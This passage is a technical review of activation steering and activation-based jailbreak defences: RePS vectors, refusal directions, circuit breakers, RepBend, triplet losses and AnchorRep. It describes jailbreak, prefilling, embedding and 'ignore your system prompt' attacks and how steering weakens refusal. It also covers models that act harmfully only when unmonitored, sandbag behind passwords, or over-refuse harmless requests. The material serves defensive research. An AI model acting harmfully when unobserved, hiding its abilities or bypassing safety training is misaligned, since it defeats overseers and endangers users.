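Wu, Yu and colleagues think BiPO fails here because its loss compares the steered model with the original, which discourages large changes. That suits a mild change of attitude, but many AxBench concepts require text that the original model would almost never write, such as an answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

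RePS drops the comparison. It scores each response by its log-probability per token under steering, and gives the steered response more weight when the original model finds it unlikely:

Δ = w · (log p(T | v) / length of T) − (log p(O | v) / length of O)

where w = log p(O) − log p(T), but never less than 1. Here O is simply the ordinary response, without the concept. A second term covers suppression. It removes whatever positive component an activation has along v, and trains the vector so that this makes the ordinary response more likely than the steered one.

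Most of the improvement over averaging comes from learning the vector from outputs, since imitation alone scores 0.65. The preference loss adds another 0.07 on the smaller models and almost nothing on the 12B model. More flexible interventions didn't help at larger sizes. On the 27B model, LoRA trained with RePS scored 0.98 and LoReFT scored 0.44, both below the single vector. Wu, Yu and colleagues say a longer search for good training settings might have helped them.

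Hewitt bases his preference for learned vectors over averages on both papers and his own *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*. The form of an intervention is what it does to the activation, and the estimator is the procedure that computes the intervention. The four vectors in the table have essentially the same form but score from 0.19 to 0.72, so a poor result for difference in means is weak evidence that adding a vector can't control a behaviour. BiPO's score also shows that gradient descent doesn't guarantee a good result unless the loss suits the task.

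Prompting still won in every column of the table but one. At layer 10 of the 2B model, a learned vector beat it by 0.756 to 0.698. But unlike a prompt, the vector needs training data, a search over settings and access to the model's activations.

### Better data for the average

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, still computed the refusal direction as a difference in means, but they used the model's own fine-tuning data. That data taught the model what to refuse, so they expected it to give a better direction than other people's prompts would. They prove that it does if the activations spread out in an ellipsoid and a flat boundary perpendicular to one of its axes separates refused from answered prompts. The difference in means then points straight at the boundary, so activations need the smallest push to cross it.

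The researchers tested this on Tülu 3 8B, whose fine-tuning data is public, and computed one vector from each of seven safety datasets, three of which were part of that data. A vector got credit for a prompt if it changed the response from refusal to compliance, or the reverse, at any of the strengths tried. This is generous, because a developer has to pick one strength in advance. The final score gives equal weight to making the model answer harmful prompts and making it refuse harmless ones.

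Vectors from Tülu's own data scored 0.924 to 0.990, and vectors from the other data scored 0.730 to 0.977. Bodin and colleagues then repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is not known to have trained on any of the seven datasets. The ordering was much the same, and the average lead of Tülu's datasets was larger (0.090, compared with 0.066 in Tülu). If training on the data had caused the lead, it should have shrunk or disappeared in Llama.

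Tülu's developers had used only some of the examples in one dataset, which allows an even cleaner check. The vector from the examples they used scored 0.924, and the vector from those they left out scored 0.928. Some safety datasets seem to yield better refusal vectors than others, regardless of the model.

Most companies don't publish their fine-tuning data, so Bodin and colleagues also tried to guess which examples a model had trained on, mainly from how easily it predicts them. For Tülu, the examples ranked most likely to be training data gave vectors that scored 0.974 to 0.979, barely above the 0.966 average for random selections. For Llama, they scored between 0.489 and 0.885, well below the random average of 0.943. Guessing can therefore do worse than random selection when the candidate examples don't include the model's real training data.

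### When a prompt is not enough

Prompting depends on the model following the prompt, and users can interfere with that. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules that the model was supposed to not follow. Users then told the model to ignore its system prompt. Higher scores in the table mean better suppression. The vector column shows scores for the RePS vector, at the better of two layers for the Gemma 2 models.

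| Model | System prompt before the request | System prompt after the request | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.561 | 0.320 | 0.952 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.427 | 0.171 | 0.870 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.734 |

The larger models also followed the attacker's instructions more readily, so the system prompt protected them less. Without an attack, prompting suppressed the AxBench concepts better, scoring 1.258 against 1.031 in the 27B model. A vector has the advantage that a user can't override it by telling the model to ignore it. Users may still find other ways round it. Hao and colleagues found inputs that reverse the behaviour a vector is meant to produce, and the attacks in the table targeted the system prompt rather than the vector.

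Models that hide their behaviour are harder to handle with prompting. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports a test on a model trained to choose harmful actions only when the prompt implied nobody was monitoring it. The experimenters learned each vector from a single prompt where the model behaved well. Adding the best vector made the model choose the harmful action on 93.4% of the prompts where it had behaved well, and subtracting it stopped 83.4% of the harmful actions. Contrastive activation addition had failed on such models because both adding and subtracting the averaged vector led to harmful choices.

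Vectors learned from a single example vary a great deal. Of 24 trained to stop Gemma 2 2B from refusing, the best had an attack success rate of 96.9%, but only three exceeded 70%. The experimenters identified the best vector by its test results, so its score is somewhat inflated. In Llama 3.1 8B, they tuned one vector on a handful of other prompts before the test, and it reached 93.1%. The post also reports a Google DeepMind finding that learned vectors no longer beat prompting at making Gemini 1.5 more truthful. The post's author replies that safety depends on cases where asking the model to behave doesn't work, so it matters less if a vector loses to a prompt on a cooperative model.

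### Side effects on fluency and refusal

The most familiar side effect of steering is worse text. Hao and colleagues found that steering vectors raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, although larger models degraded less. A weaker tendency to refuse is harder for users to notice than an answer that makes no sense, because the model still answers ordinary questions as before.

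*Steering Externalities* (2026) examined vectors that developers might add for commercial reasons, such as making a model more compliant or getting it to format its answers as JSON, a standard data format. Although the training data were harmless, the vectors raised attack success rates in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma models. Attacks that adapt to the model's responses succeeded up to 99% of the time. The attackers did not need access to activations, because the developer had already added the vector. A compliance vector would be expected to work against refusal, but the JSON result is more worrying because the format has nothing to do with safety.

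Steering towards a harmless trait can have the same effect. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In the most striking example, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 4% of harmful requests without steering and to 42% when steered towards "self-awareness". Adding simple jailbreak prompts to this steering raised the figure to 80%. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites an earlier warning, *The Rogue Scalpel: Activation steering compromises LLM safety* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025).

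A steering vector may weaken refusal because it points partly away from the refusal direction. If, for example, the unit vector for JSON formatting has a dot product of −0.2 with the refusal direction, adding it at strength 10 moves every activation 2 units away from refusal, which may be enough to make the model answer a harmful prompt. The measurements in *Steering Externalities* are consistent with this explanation. The vectors moved the activations of harmful prompts towards those of benign ones and made the usual opening words of a refusal less likely.

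Subtracting the refusal component from a steering vector might not stop the vector from weakening refusal, because refusal seems to involve several directions. Conditional steering could switch a formatting vector off for harmful prompts, but only for those that its detector recognises. Tests run before a vector is added don't cover the system that users get. *Steering Externalities* recommends attacking a steered model before release, as developers would a newly trained one, and including steering in safety audits. It leaves designing vectors that preserve refusal to future work.

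## Training experiments: contrastive losses that separate harmful from benign activations

A training loss can change activations differently on different text, whereas a steering vector pushes every activation the same way. Three defences, circuit breakers (2024), RepBend (2025) and a method based on the triplet loss (2025), train a model to move its activations on harmful text away from their old positions while holding its activations on benign text in place. All three made models much harder to jailbreak in the original tests, but it is less clear why. Most of the triplet method's advantage over circuit breakers seems to come from making harmful activations resemble one another, and little of it from separating them from benign ones.

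### Circuit breakers

Attackers can phrase a harmful request in endless ways, but the model must compute the harmful answer whichever phrasing works. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) therefore train on harmful answers rather than attacks. They change the activations behind those answers so that if a model starts to write one, it can't finish.

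They keep a frozen copy of the model and run both versions on the same text. Write b and h for the frozen model's activations on benign and harmful text, and b′ and h′ for the trained model's. The loss has two parts:

retain loss = | b′ − b |

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h′, h))

Before training, the two models are identical, so the retain loss is 0 and the rerouting loss is 1. The rerouting loss reaches 0 when h′ is at right angles to h, and the maximum keeps it at 0 when the cosine is negative.

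At step t of T, the rerouting loss has weight α(1 − t/2T) and the retain loss has weight αt/2T. For Llama 3 8B, α was 10, so the weights start at 10 and 0 and end at 5 and 5. The early steps therefore mainly disrupt the harmful activations, and later steps put more weight on keeping the benign ones intact. Training took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on one GPU.

The loss applies to layers 10 and 20, and only layers 0 to 20 have trainable add-on matrices. The later layers stay frozen and usually turn the displaced activations into nonsense. Under attack, a circuit-broken model often begins a harmful answer, then switches to meaningless text before it gives any useful information. In one test on Mistral 7B, Zou and colleagues began the model's answer with the first words of a drug recipe. The activations changed sharply while the model was still reading those words. When the drug's name had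 hyphens between its letters, they changed only after the model began writing.

An uncensored model wrote the harmful requests and answers for training, and the benign text was mostly ordinary conversation. Zou and colleagues adjusted the training data for Llama 3 in two ways because it already refuses most harmful requests. A request followed by a harmful answer may not put such a model in the state it is in when a jailbreak works, so they deleted the request from some examples and kept the answer. This lowered the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also added refusals to the benign text so that the model would keep its ability to refuse. Without these refusals, attack success fell to 0.6%, but the score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, dropped from 8.0 to 7.7.

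### The original robustness results

The table gives attack success rates before and after training. In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. The embedding attack optimises the vectors that enter the first layer, which no user could do by typing. The last attack listed is activation steering with a vector that turns the model away from refusal.

| Attack | Mistral 7B, before | Mistral 7B, after | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after |
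|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Steering | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

The method's main attraction is that its training included none of these attacks. A version of Mistral that other researchers had trained specifically against GCG resisted that attack slightly better (7.8%) but averaged 31.7% across the ten tests. Its MT-Bench score was 6.0, compared with 7.6 for the ordinary model and 7.5 for the circuit-broken one.

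Zou and colleagues also extended the method to a model that reads images and to one that uses software tools. When an attacker forced the tool-using model, Llama 3, to begin with a particular tool, it carried out harmful actions on 82% of requests before training and 14% after.

They also tested whether changing the activations is necessary, by comparing circuit breakers with probes trained on the same data. The model was stopped whenever a probe flagged a token as harmful, and the threshold was set so that both methods refused about as many harmless requests. Across five tests on Llama 3, attack success was 32.6% with no defence, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network as the probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. On Mistral the figures were 80.6%, 19.0%, 14.3% and 11.2%. Monitoring the activations without changing them therefore gave most of the protection. However, the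 probes had an easier test, because the attackers didn't know about them and didn't try to fool them.

The right angle doesn't seem to be special either. Zou and colleagues also tried training harmful activations towards random vectors. In Llama 3, training towards one fixed random vector failed to converge, and drawing a new vector at each step gave an attack success rate of 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss. In Mistral, the fixed random vector gave a lower attack success rate than the cosine loss (2.8% compared with 7.0%), but it lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.5 to 7.1. The choice of target mainly affects training stability and how much ability the model loses.

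The method also needs harmful examples that cover the range of harms well, though it doesn't need examples of attacks. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, protection was strongest within that category. Broad categories such as illegal activities transferred better to the others than narrow ones such as cybercrime.

### RepBend

RepBend pushes harmful activations away by distance instead of angle. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, use a loss with four terms:

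loss = ½ | b′ − b | − α | h′ − h | − β · c + γ · KL

The first term keeps benign activations in place, and the second lowers the loss when harmful ones move. In the third, c is the average cosine similarity between the trained model's activations on different unsafe examples, so minimising the loss makes these activations point in more similar directions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the trained model's next-token probabilities on benign text differ from the original model's, and is 0 when they are identical.

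The second term has no lower bound. With α at 0.5, the value Yousefpour and colleagues chose, moving benign activations by 10 units and harmful ones by 100 contributes 5 − 50 = −45 to the loss. Doubling both movements contributes −90. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by moving all the activations further, so someone has to decide when to stop. Yousefpour and colleagues stopped after 450 steps for Llama 3 8B and 300 for Mistral 7B, after searching over training lengths and other settings. They warn that results can be sensitive to the weights of the four terms.

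The unsafe examples include harmful requests followed by refusals as well as by harmful answers. These refusals also count as safe text, so the first term holds them near their original positions. The third term pulls all the unsafe examples together, so it may move the harmful answers towards the refusals. This would help explain why models trained with RepBend usually refuse in proper sentences; Llama 3, for example, produced garbled text on only 3 of 320 harmful requests. But if an attacker forces the model to start a harmful answer, it drifts into random tokens, much as a circuit-broken model does.

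RepBend lowered the average success rate of eight attacks from 34.0% to 3.1% on Llama 3 and from 60.6% to 3.2% on Mistral. Circuit breakers trained on the same data lowered it to 8.6% and 19.2%. Yousefpour and colleagues also removed the refusal direction from the weights, as Arditi and colleagues had done. After this change, the original Llama 3 complied with 80.3% of direct harmful requests, the released circuit-breaker model with 33.8% and the RepBend model with 5.9%. SCAV, an attack on the embeddings, still succeeded 39.1% of the time against the RepBend model, compared with 58.4% against the original.

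These comparisons depend on the circuit-breaker model used. On Mistral, the released model resisted attacks better than the version Yousefpour and colleagues trained (11.7% against 19.2%), but it also refused more harmless requests. *AnchorRep* (2026) found that the released Llama 3 version scored 0.76 points above the original model on MT-Bench, while a version retrained with the official recipe scored 0.18 points below it, but did not investigate why. For other models, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports that circuit breakers needed 500 training steps instead of 150.

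### The triplet loss

Researchers originally developed the triplet loss for recognising faces. It takes an anchor, a positive example that should be close to the anchor and a negative example that should be far away, and it asks only that the positive be closer than the negative by some margin. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, apply it to harmful activations as follows:

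harmful loss = max(0, d(h′, μ) − d(h′, h) + m)

Here d is a distance, m is the margin, and μ is the mean of the trained model's harmful activations in the current batch. The loss pushes the anchor, the new harmful activation h′, to be closer to μ than to its own old position.

Before training, h′ and h are the same, so the distance between them is 0. If h′ is 0.6 away from the mean and the margin is 0.5, the loss is 0.6 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.1. If training brings h′ to within 0.1 of the mean and moves it 0.9 from its old position, the sum becomes 0.1 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.3, which the maximum raises to 0. The example then contributes no gradient, so the distances can't grow without limit as they can in RepBend.

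Benign activations have their own term:

benign loss = max(0, d(b′, b) − d(b′, μ) + m)

The new benign activation, b′, should be closer to its old position than to the harmful mean. (One equation in the paper measures the distance to the harmful mean from a harmful activation, but the training algorithm measures it from the benign one, which is the version that makes sense.) With a margin of 0.5 and a harmful mean 0.3 away, the loss before training is 0 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2. It falls to 0 if the harmful mean moves to a distance of 0.5 or more while b′ stays where it is, so separating the two classes doesn't require benign activations to move.

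The full loss adds the same kind of KL term as RepBend, with weights of 0.5 for the benign loss, 0.4 for the harmful loss and 0.9 for the KL term. Simko and colleagues used a balanced mixture of Euclidean and cosine distance, with margins of 500 for benign and 1,500 for harmful activations. Since the cosine distance between two activations can't exceed 2, the Euclidean part probably makes up nearly all of the combined distance, unless the code sums the distances over many tokens.

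The two earlier losses are close relatives. If d is the cosine distance, 1 − cos(h′, h), and we drop the distance to the mean and set the margin to 1, the harmful loss becomes

max(0, 1 − (1 − cos(h′, h))) = max(0, cos(h′, h))

which is exactly the rerouting loss of circuit breakers. RepBend, without its KL term, corresponds to a margin so large that training never satisfies it.

### Four properties of the new activations

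Simko and colleagues designed the loss to give the trained model's activations four properties. The table shows which of these properties each loss encourages.

| Property | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign activations stay near their old positions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful activations leave their old positions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful activations resemble one another | No | Yes | Yes |
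| Harmful and benign activations differ | No | No | Yes |

Keeping benign activations near their original positions should preserve the model's behaviour on benign text. Moving harmful activations away from their original positions should prevent later layers from using them as before. If harmful activations are all similar, later layers have little information to distinguish one harmful request from another, so the model should give a uniform response, such as a refusal, instead of a detailed answer. The model can treat harmful and benign text differently only if their activations differ.

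Moving harmful activations away from their old positions doesn't necessarily separate them from benign ones. Suppose benign text sits at (1, 0) and harmful text at (0, 1). Training with circuit breakers can bring the loss to 0 by moving the harmful text to (1, 0), which is at right angles to its old position but exactly on top of the benign text. Training may still separate the two without a loss term that compares them. Yousefpour and colleagues measured larger distances between safe and unsafe activations after RepBend, whose loss has no such term, especially in the later layers.

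### Generating hard examples during training

A chat model's activations on a plainly worded harmful request may be a poor guide to its state during a successful jailbreak. Zou and colleagues dealt with this by deleting requests from the training text. Simko and colleagues instead attack the model during training to produce harmful activations that look benign. They call these hard negatives, a term from contrastive learning for examples that are easy to confuse with the other class.

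To produce activations from an attacked model, the researchers insert a small linear module between two layers, at a random position among the first 20 or so, and train it to change the activations so that the model writes harmful answers. They then train the defence on a mixture of 70% ordinary harmful activations and 30% activations from the attacked model. Every 30 steps they train a new module at another random layer. In between, they keep updating the current one, because an attack on an earlier version of the model may no longer work. Moving the module prevents the defence from learning to block attacks at only one layer.

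Training with hard negatives took up to 12 hours on one H200, while training a circuit breaker took 20 minutes on a slower processor. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) point out in *Decoy Direction Optimization* that developers have to repeat this kind of safety training for each new version of a model.

### How much the triplet method improved robustness

Simko and colleagues trained on 10,000 benign and 10,000 harmful examples. They report that attack success on Llama 3 8B fell from 29% to 5% under embedding attacks and from 14% to 0% under REINFORCE-GCG, which optimises text added to the prompt. Both falls are relative to the circuit-breaker model, not the undefended one, and the two results use different judges and different versions of the method. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate according to the HarmBench classifier, followed by the rate according to StrongREJECT, a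 classifier that grades how harmful an answer is.

| Llama 3 8B | REINFORCE-GCG | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 52.5 / 40.0 | 100.0 / 90.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8 / 3.8 | 90.2 / 29.3 |
| RepBend | 11.3 / 6.3 | 73.2 / 39.0 |
| Triplet | 0.0 / 0.0 | 65.9 / 12.2 |
| Triplet with hard negatives | 3.8 / 2.5 | 75.6 / 4.9 |

The measured success rate of the embedding attack depends heavily on the judge. Simko and colleagues found that HarmBench's verdict tends to depend on the opening words, so an answer that starts by complying and then turns into nonsense counts as a success. StrongREJECT seems to be a better measure of whether the attacker got any help. But a rate of 76% on HarmBench means that the defended model usually still begins to comply, and the protection then depends on its output becoming incoherent before it writes anything useful.

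The embedding figures come from 41 harmful requests. Simko and colleagues ran the attack on each one with six settings and counted the most harmful result, so 4.9% means that two requests succeeded. Trying several settings was important because a test with only one could have ranked either defence first. With one setting, the attack succeeded on 20% of requests against RepBend and 2% against circuit breakers, as scored by StrongREJECT. With another, the rates were 2% and 12%.

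The triplet model's advantage is much smaller on Mistral 7B. As scored by StrongREJECT, the embedding attack succeeded on 34.1% of requests against the triplet model and 41.5% against circuit breakers, a difference of three requests. As scored by HarmBench, the triplet model did worse, with a success rate of 97.6% for the attack against 85.4% for circuit breakers. Simko and colleagues used the same settings as for Llama and suggest that Mistral may need its own.

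They also proposed a geometric measure of how well a defence generalises. They translated harmful requests and answers into five languages or randomly changed the capitalisation, then compared how far training had moved the activations for the original and altered text. If the activations moved by 10 units for the original and 6 for the least affected variant, the ratio is 0.6. Using Euclidean distance, these worst-case ratios averaged 0.63 for circuit breakers, 0.70 for RepBend and 0.80 for the triplet method with or without hard negatives. But despite its higher ratio, RepBend did worse than circuit breakers under the embedding attack according to StrongREJECT, and hard negatives improved the triplet method's result without changing its ratio. The measure can show that a defence affects unfamiliar text, but it can't replace testing the model with attacks.

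### Benign performance and over-refusal

On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the triplet models scored close to the original Llama 3. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the plain version scored 74.3% and the version with hard negatives 74.9%, compared with 75.4% for both the original model and circuit breakers. The released RepBend model scored 49.1%, and its score for written answers on TruthfulQA fell from 46.4% to 2.1%. In some answers, it began solving a harmless mathematics problem and then produced repeated fragments of words.

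Yousefpour and colleagues had reported only a small drop on GSM8K, from 74.5% to 73.0%. The two teams may have formatted the questions differently, which could affect a defence that breaks the model on unfamiliar activations. Their results disagree only for Llama 3, since Simko and colleagues found no loss on GSM8K for the Mistral version of RepBend.

Simko and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, which is a serious gap for a method meant to separate harmful from benign text. Zou and colleagues checked 500 real requests from chatbot users and found that refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral. Most such requests do not resemble harmful ones. Yousefpour and colleagues tested harder cases, using XSTest and the harmless WildJailbreak prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each version of Llama 3 8B answered.

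| Llama 3 8B | XSTest | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1 | 92.0 |
| Circuit breakers, as released | 85.8 | 52.4 |
| Circuit breakers, retrained | 84.4 | 89.2 |
| RepBend | 84.1 | 89.2 |

The released circuit-breaker model performs well on XSTest, but Zou and colleagues had included XSTest in its benign training text. It failed to answer nearly half of the harmless prompts in the other set. The retrained version used essentially the same loss and answered 89.2% of them, probably because its training data included harmless requests with adversarial wording. Over-refusal here seems to depend more on the benign examples than on the geometry targeted by the loss.

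Evidence from ordinary fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained two Llama 3 models on the prompts that most often got harmful answers from them, paired with safe answers the models had written themselves. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 11.5% and 20.1% to between 1% and 3%, but refusals of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. Mixing in an equal number of such harmless prompts reduced these refusals to 30–51% in the larger model and 52–72% in the smaller one, while attack success rose by 2 to 6 percentage points. Hard negatives in the triplet method may also increase refusals of harmless prompts, since they are chosen as the harmful activations that look most benign.

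### Choosing where harmful activations should go

Circuit breakers leave the new position of harmful activations open, and Zou and colleagues suggested that later work might send them towards a refusal direction. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, do something close to this. They use the separate harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues had found. If p and q are the cosines of a harmful prompt's activations with these two directions, the loss is

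max(0, m − p) + max(0, m − q)

With a margin of 0.4, a jailbreak that leaves the cosine p at 0.5 but lowers the refusal cosine q to 0.1 gives a loss of 0 + 0.3 = 0.3, so training raises only q. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive value of p or q.

Chua and colleagues apply the same idea to the first 32 tokens of the answer, because they found that a model's activations often reflect harmful content as it writes, even when the attack hid the harm in the prompt. The method cut the average attack success rate by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen2.5 7B, and over-refusal fell below the original models' level. The full loss also trains the model directly on refusal text, so these figures don't measure the effect of separating the activations alone.

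Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, start each training step by selecting jailbreak prompts that the current model fails to refuse and creating variants of them. They then train the model both to refuse and to move its activations towards the average for safe examples. On a mixture of six kinds of jailbreak, attack success fell from 21.2% to 4.4% in Llama 2 7B, but only from 16.4% to 12.2% in Llama 3 8B.

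### Which part of the loss produces the gain

The triplet method differs from circuit breakers in several ways, so its better results don't show that the contrast between harmful and benign activations is responsible. To test this, Simko and colleagues trained four versions of Llama 3, each using more of the method than the last. The table gives the number of successful embedding attacks out of 41.

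| Version | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful activations leave their old positions | 38 | 9 |
| Also resemble one another | 32 | 3 |
| Also differ from benign activations | 27 | 5 |
| Also trained on hard negatives | 31 | 2 |

Making harmful activations resemble one another (clustering) was the only addition that helped according to both judges. Separating them from benign activations helped according to HarmBench but not StrongREJECT, while hard negatives helped according to StrongREJECT but not HarmBench. Under the GCG attack, separation reduced the few remaining successes to zero. Simko and colleagues conclude that the separation term is important, but these results are weak support for it, since different outcomes on a few requests would change the results. The evidence for clustering is stronger because Yousefpour and colleagues independently found that it helps. When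 they removed the clustering term from RepBend, harmful answers increased sharply, while all the positive weights they tried worked about equally well.

All four versions include the KL term, so the comparison can't show what anchoring the model to its original outputs contributes. RepBend again offers some evidence. The model refused more harmless prompts without its KL term, and gave more harmful answers with a large one. The anchor therefore seems to protect usefulness but reduce robustness somewhat, as expected of a term that resists change. The simplest triplet version also adds the KL term to something like the circuit-breaker loss, along with new data, a different distance and longer training. StrongREJECT counted 9 successful attacks against it, compared with 12 against the released circuit-breaker model, so all those changes together made little difference.

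The remaining possibility is that the same data and anchor would work as well with an ordinary loss on the outputs, without the activation terms. Yousefpour and colleagues came close to testing this when they compared RepBend with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which lowers the probability of harmful answers and uses a KL anchor on benign text, but has no term for activations. On Llama 3, attacks made through prompts succeeded 1.1% of the time with NPO and 3.0% with RepBend. For the three attacks that need access to the model's internals or control over the start of its answer, the success rate was 26.5% with NPO and 3.3% with RepBend. NPO also answered only 43.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compared with RepBend's 89.2%. Training on activations therefore seems to help most when the attacker can do more than write a prompt.

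## Stress tests of models trained with activation losses

Other teams have since attacked these models, retrained them and examined the internals of related ones. The defences still stop most jailbreaks developed on a different model, but attackers with access to a model's internals are much more successful than the first results suggested. Growing evidence also suggests that this kind of training usually blocks access to harmful knowledge without removing it.

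### Attacks on the input embeddings

Embedding attacks, which adjust the vectors that enter the first layer, require a copy of the weights. Zou and colleagues found in 2024 that these attacks rarely succeeded against circuit-broken Llama 3 8B, but Schwinn and Geisler showed the same year that they could get past circuit breakers. *AnchorRep*, a September 2026 paper, cites Schwinn and Geisler's result as evidence against every defence that works on activations, including its own. That is too broad a reading, because the result predates RepBend and the triplet method, which came out in 2025.

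Later training reduced the weakness but did not remove it. Under Simko and colleagues' stronger embedding attack, both their triplet model with hard negatives and the released circuit breaker model began to answer most harmful requests, but the triplet model gave useful answers much less often.

### Attacks developed on other models

AnchorRep is a defence against jailbreaks that attackers develop on one open model and then use on another. It trains a model so that the pattern of similarities among its activations on harmful prompts no longer matches the pattern in a different, frozen model. Other loss terms pull those activations towards a refusal direction and keep the model's activations and outputs on harmless text close to those of the original model.

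The main test used 1,900 attack prompts developed on 19 other models. The table compares AnchorRep with the earlier defences. Its last two columns give the percentage of gibberish answers and the percentage-point change in the refusal rate on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Model | Defence | Successful attacks (%) | Gibberish (%) | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
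| Llama 3 8B | Circuit breakers | 0 | 77.1 | −48.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | RepBend | 1.0 | 0.1 | +9.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Triplet | 0.1 | 28.4 | −1.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | AnchorRep | 1.1 | 0 | −7.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Circuit breakers | 1.0 | 22.1 | −2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | RepBend | 1.9 | 10.0 | +9.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Triplet | 1.8 | 33.6 | +17.6 |
| Mistral 7B | AnchorRep | 1.0 | 0 | +4.1 |

All four defences stopped nearly every attack, so what distinguishes them is the damage they did to harmless answers. Circuit breakers seem to have cut over-refusal in Llama 3 by almost half the requests, but the model was answering most of them with gibberish, which doesn't count as refusing. A developer who measured only refusals would have seen a large improvement. (The AnchorRep team tuned its own method separately for each model, which may have widened the gap.)

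AnchorRep worked less well when attackers could work directly on the defended model. It lowered the success rate of embedding attacks by 28 percentage points in Llama 3 and 42 in Mistral, but by only 4 to 8 in the other three models. Two of those three have 14 billion parameters, and embedding attacks still succeeded against them 40–88% of the time. An attack that rewords the request succeeded 42% of the time against the defended Llama 3, compared with 50% against the original.

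Defended models sometimes responded to attacks with fluent answers that had no usable content, such as instructions involving an invented device. People checked every apparent jailbreak of a defended model and discarded the empty ones. This is reasonable, but it can only lower the attack success rate.

*AnchorRep* calls the push away from the other model's geometry its core security mechanism, but its own tests on Mistral don't really support this. Without that term, no attacks succeeded, while refusals of harmless OR-Bench requests rose by 32.4 points. Attacks succeeded most often after removal of the term that trains the model on the text of refusals, when 6% of the transferred attacks worked. In Mistral, at least, changing the geometry seems to have limited over-refusal, and other parts of the loss were enough to stop the attacks. Even the effect on over-refusal was erratic, since a weak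 version of the geometric term raised it by 76.4 points, more than removing the term did.

### Two versions of the same circuit breaker

Many comparisons use the circuit-broken Llama 3 that Zou and colleagues released. The AnchorRep team tested it on MT-Bench, which scores conversation on a ten-point scale. The original Llama 3 scored 6.44. Compared with the original, the released circuit-broken model scored 0.76 points higher, and a version the team retrained from the official recipe scored 0.18 points lower.

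The gain in the released version is spurious. In 75% of its answers, the model continued past the end of its turn and generated more of the conversation. Its first answers were 58% longer on average, and the language model used as a judge appears to have scored length as thoroughness. On one coding question, both models wrote the same code, but the released circuit breaker then added a made-up exchange praising it. The judge gave the original model 5 out of 10 and the circuit breaker 9.

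*AnchorRep* traces the fault to a setting in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The released version has an end-of-text marker where Llama 3 normally has an end-of-turn marker. If the training code used that setting, the model never learned where to stop. The retrained version kept the normal marker and didn't run on.

Any comparison in which a language model graded the released version's chat answers therefore overrates circuit breakers. A rival defence that left the original answers unchanged would seem 0.76 points worse. The fault should have less effect on tests with one checkable answer, such as school mathematics problems. It is also no reason to doubt that circuit breakers lower attack success, since the retrained version stopped the transferred attacks too.

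The retrained version isn't a neutral baseline either, because it answered 77% of the OR-Bench requests with gibberish. The version that Yousefpour and colleagues retrained on their own data, however, answered far more of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts than the released version did. All three versions use essentially the same loss, so a result for "circuit breakers" is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which version it used and tests ordinary answers as well as refusals.

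### Whether the knowledge is still there

A model that answers a harmful request with gibberish may have lost the relevant knowledge or only the ability to express it. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) tried to recover hidden abilities by editing activations. They mostly used password-locked models, which are trained to answer questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. Like Marshall and colleagues' correction to ablation, their method replaces an activation's component along a direction with a reference value, in this case the component's average when the password is present.

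In Qwen2.5 1.5B, this component was −28 without the password and 68 with it. Accuracy stayed low until the component had moved about 61% of the way from the first value to the second, to roughly 31, and then jumped. Ablation sets the component to 0, which is 29% of the way, and recovered only 26% of the lost accuracy. Setting it to the value it has with the password at a few chosen layers recovered 94–101% of the lost accuracy in eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

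The method failed when Le and colleagues added circuit breaking to the password lock. Even an edit that restored the unlocked geometry recovered nothing. They attribute this to the circuit breaker disrupting the activations again in later layers on every run. A circuit breaker can therefore withstand a fixed edit that takes little compute and completely undoes a simpler lock. But the knowledge may still be intact, because the edit would fail in the same way if the model only kept losing access to it.

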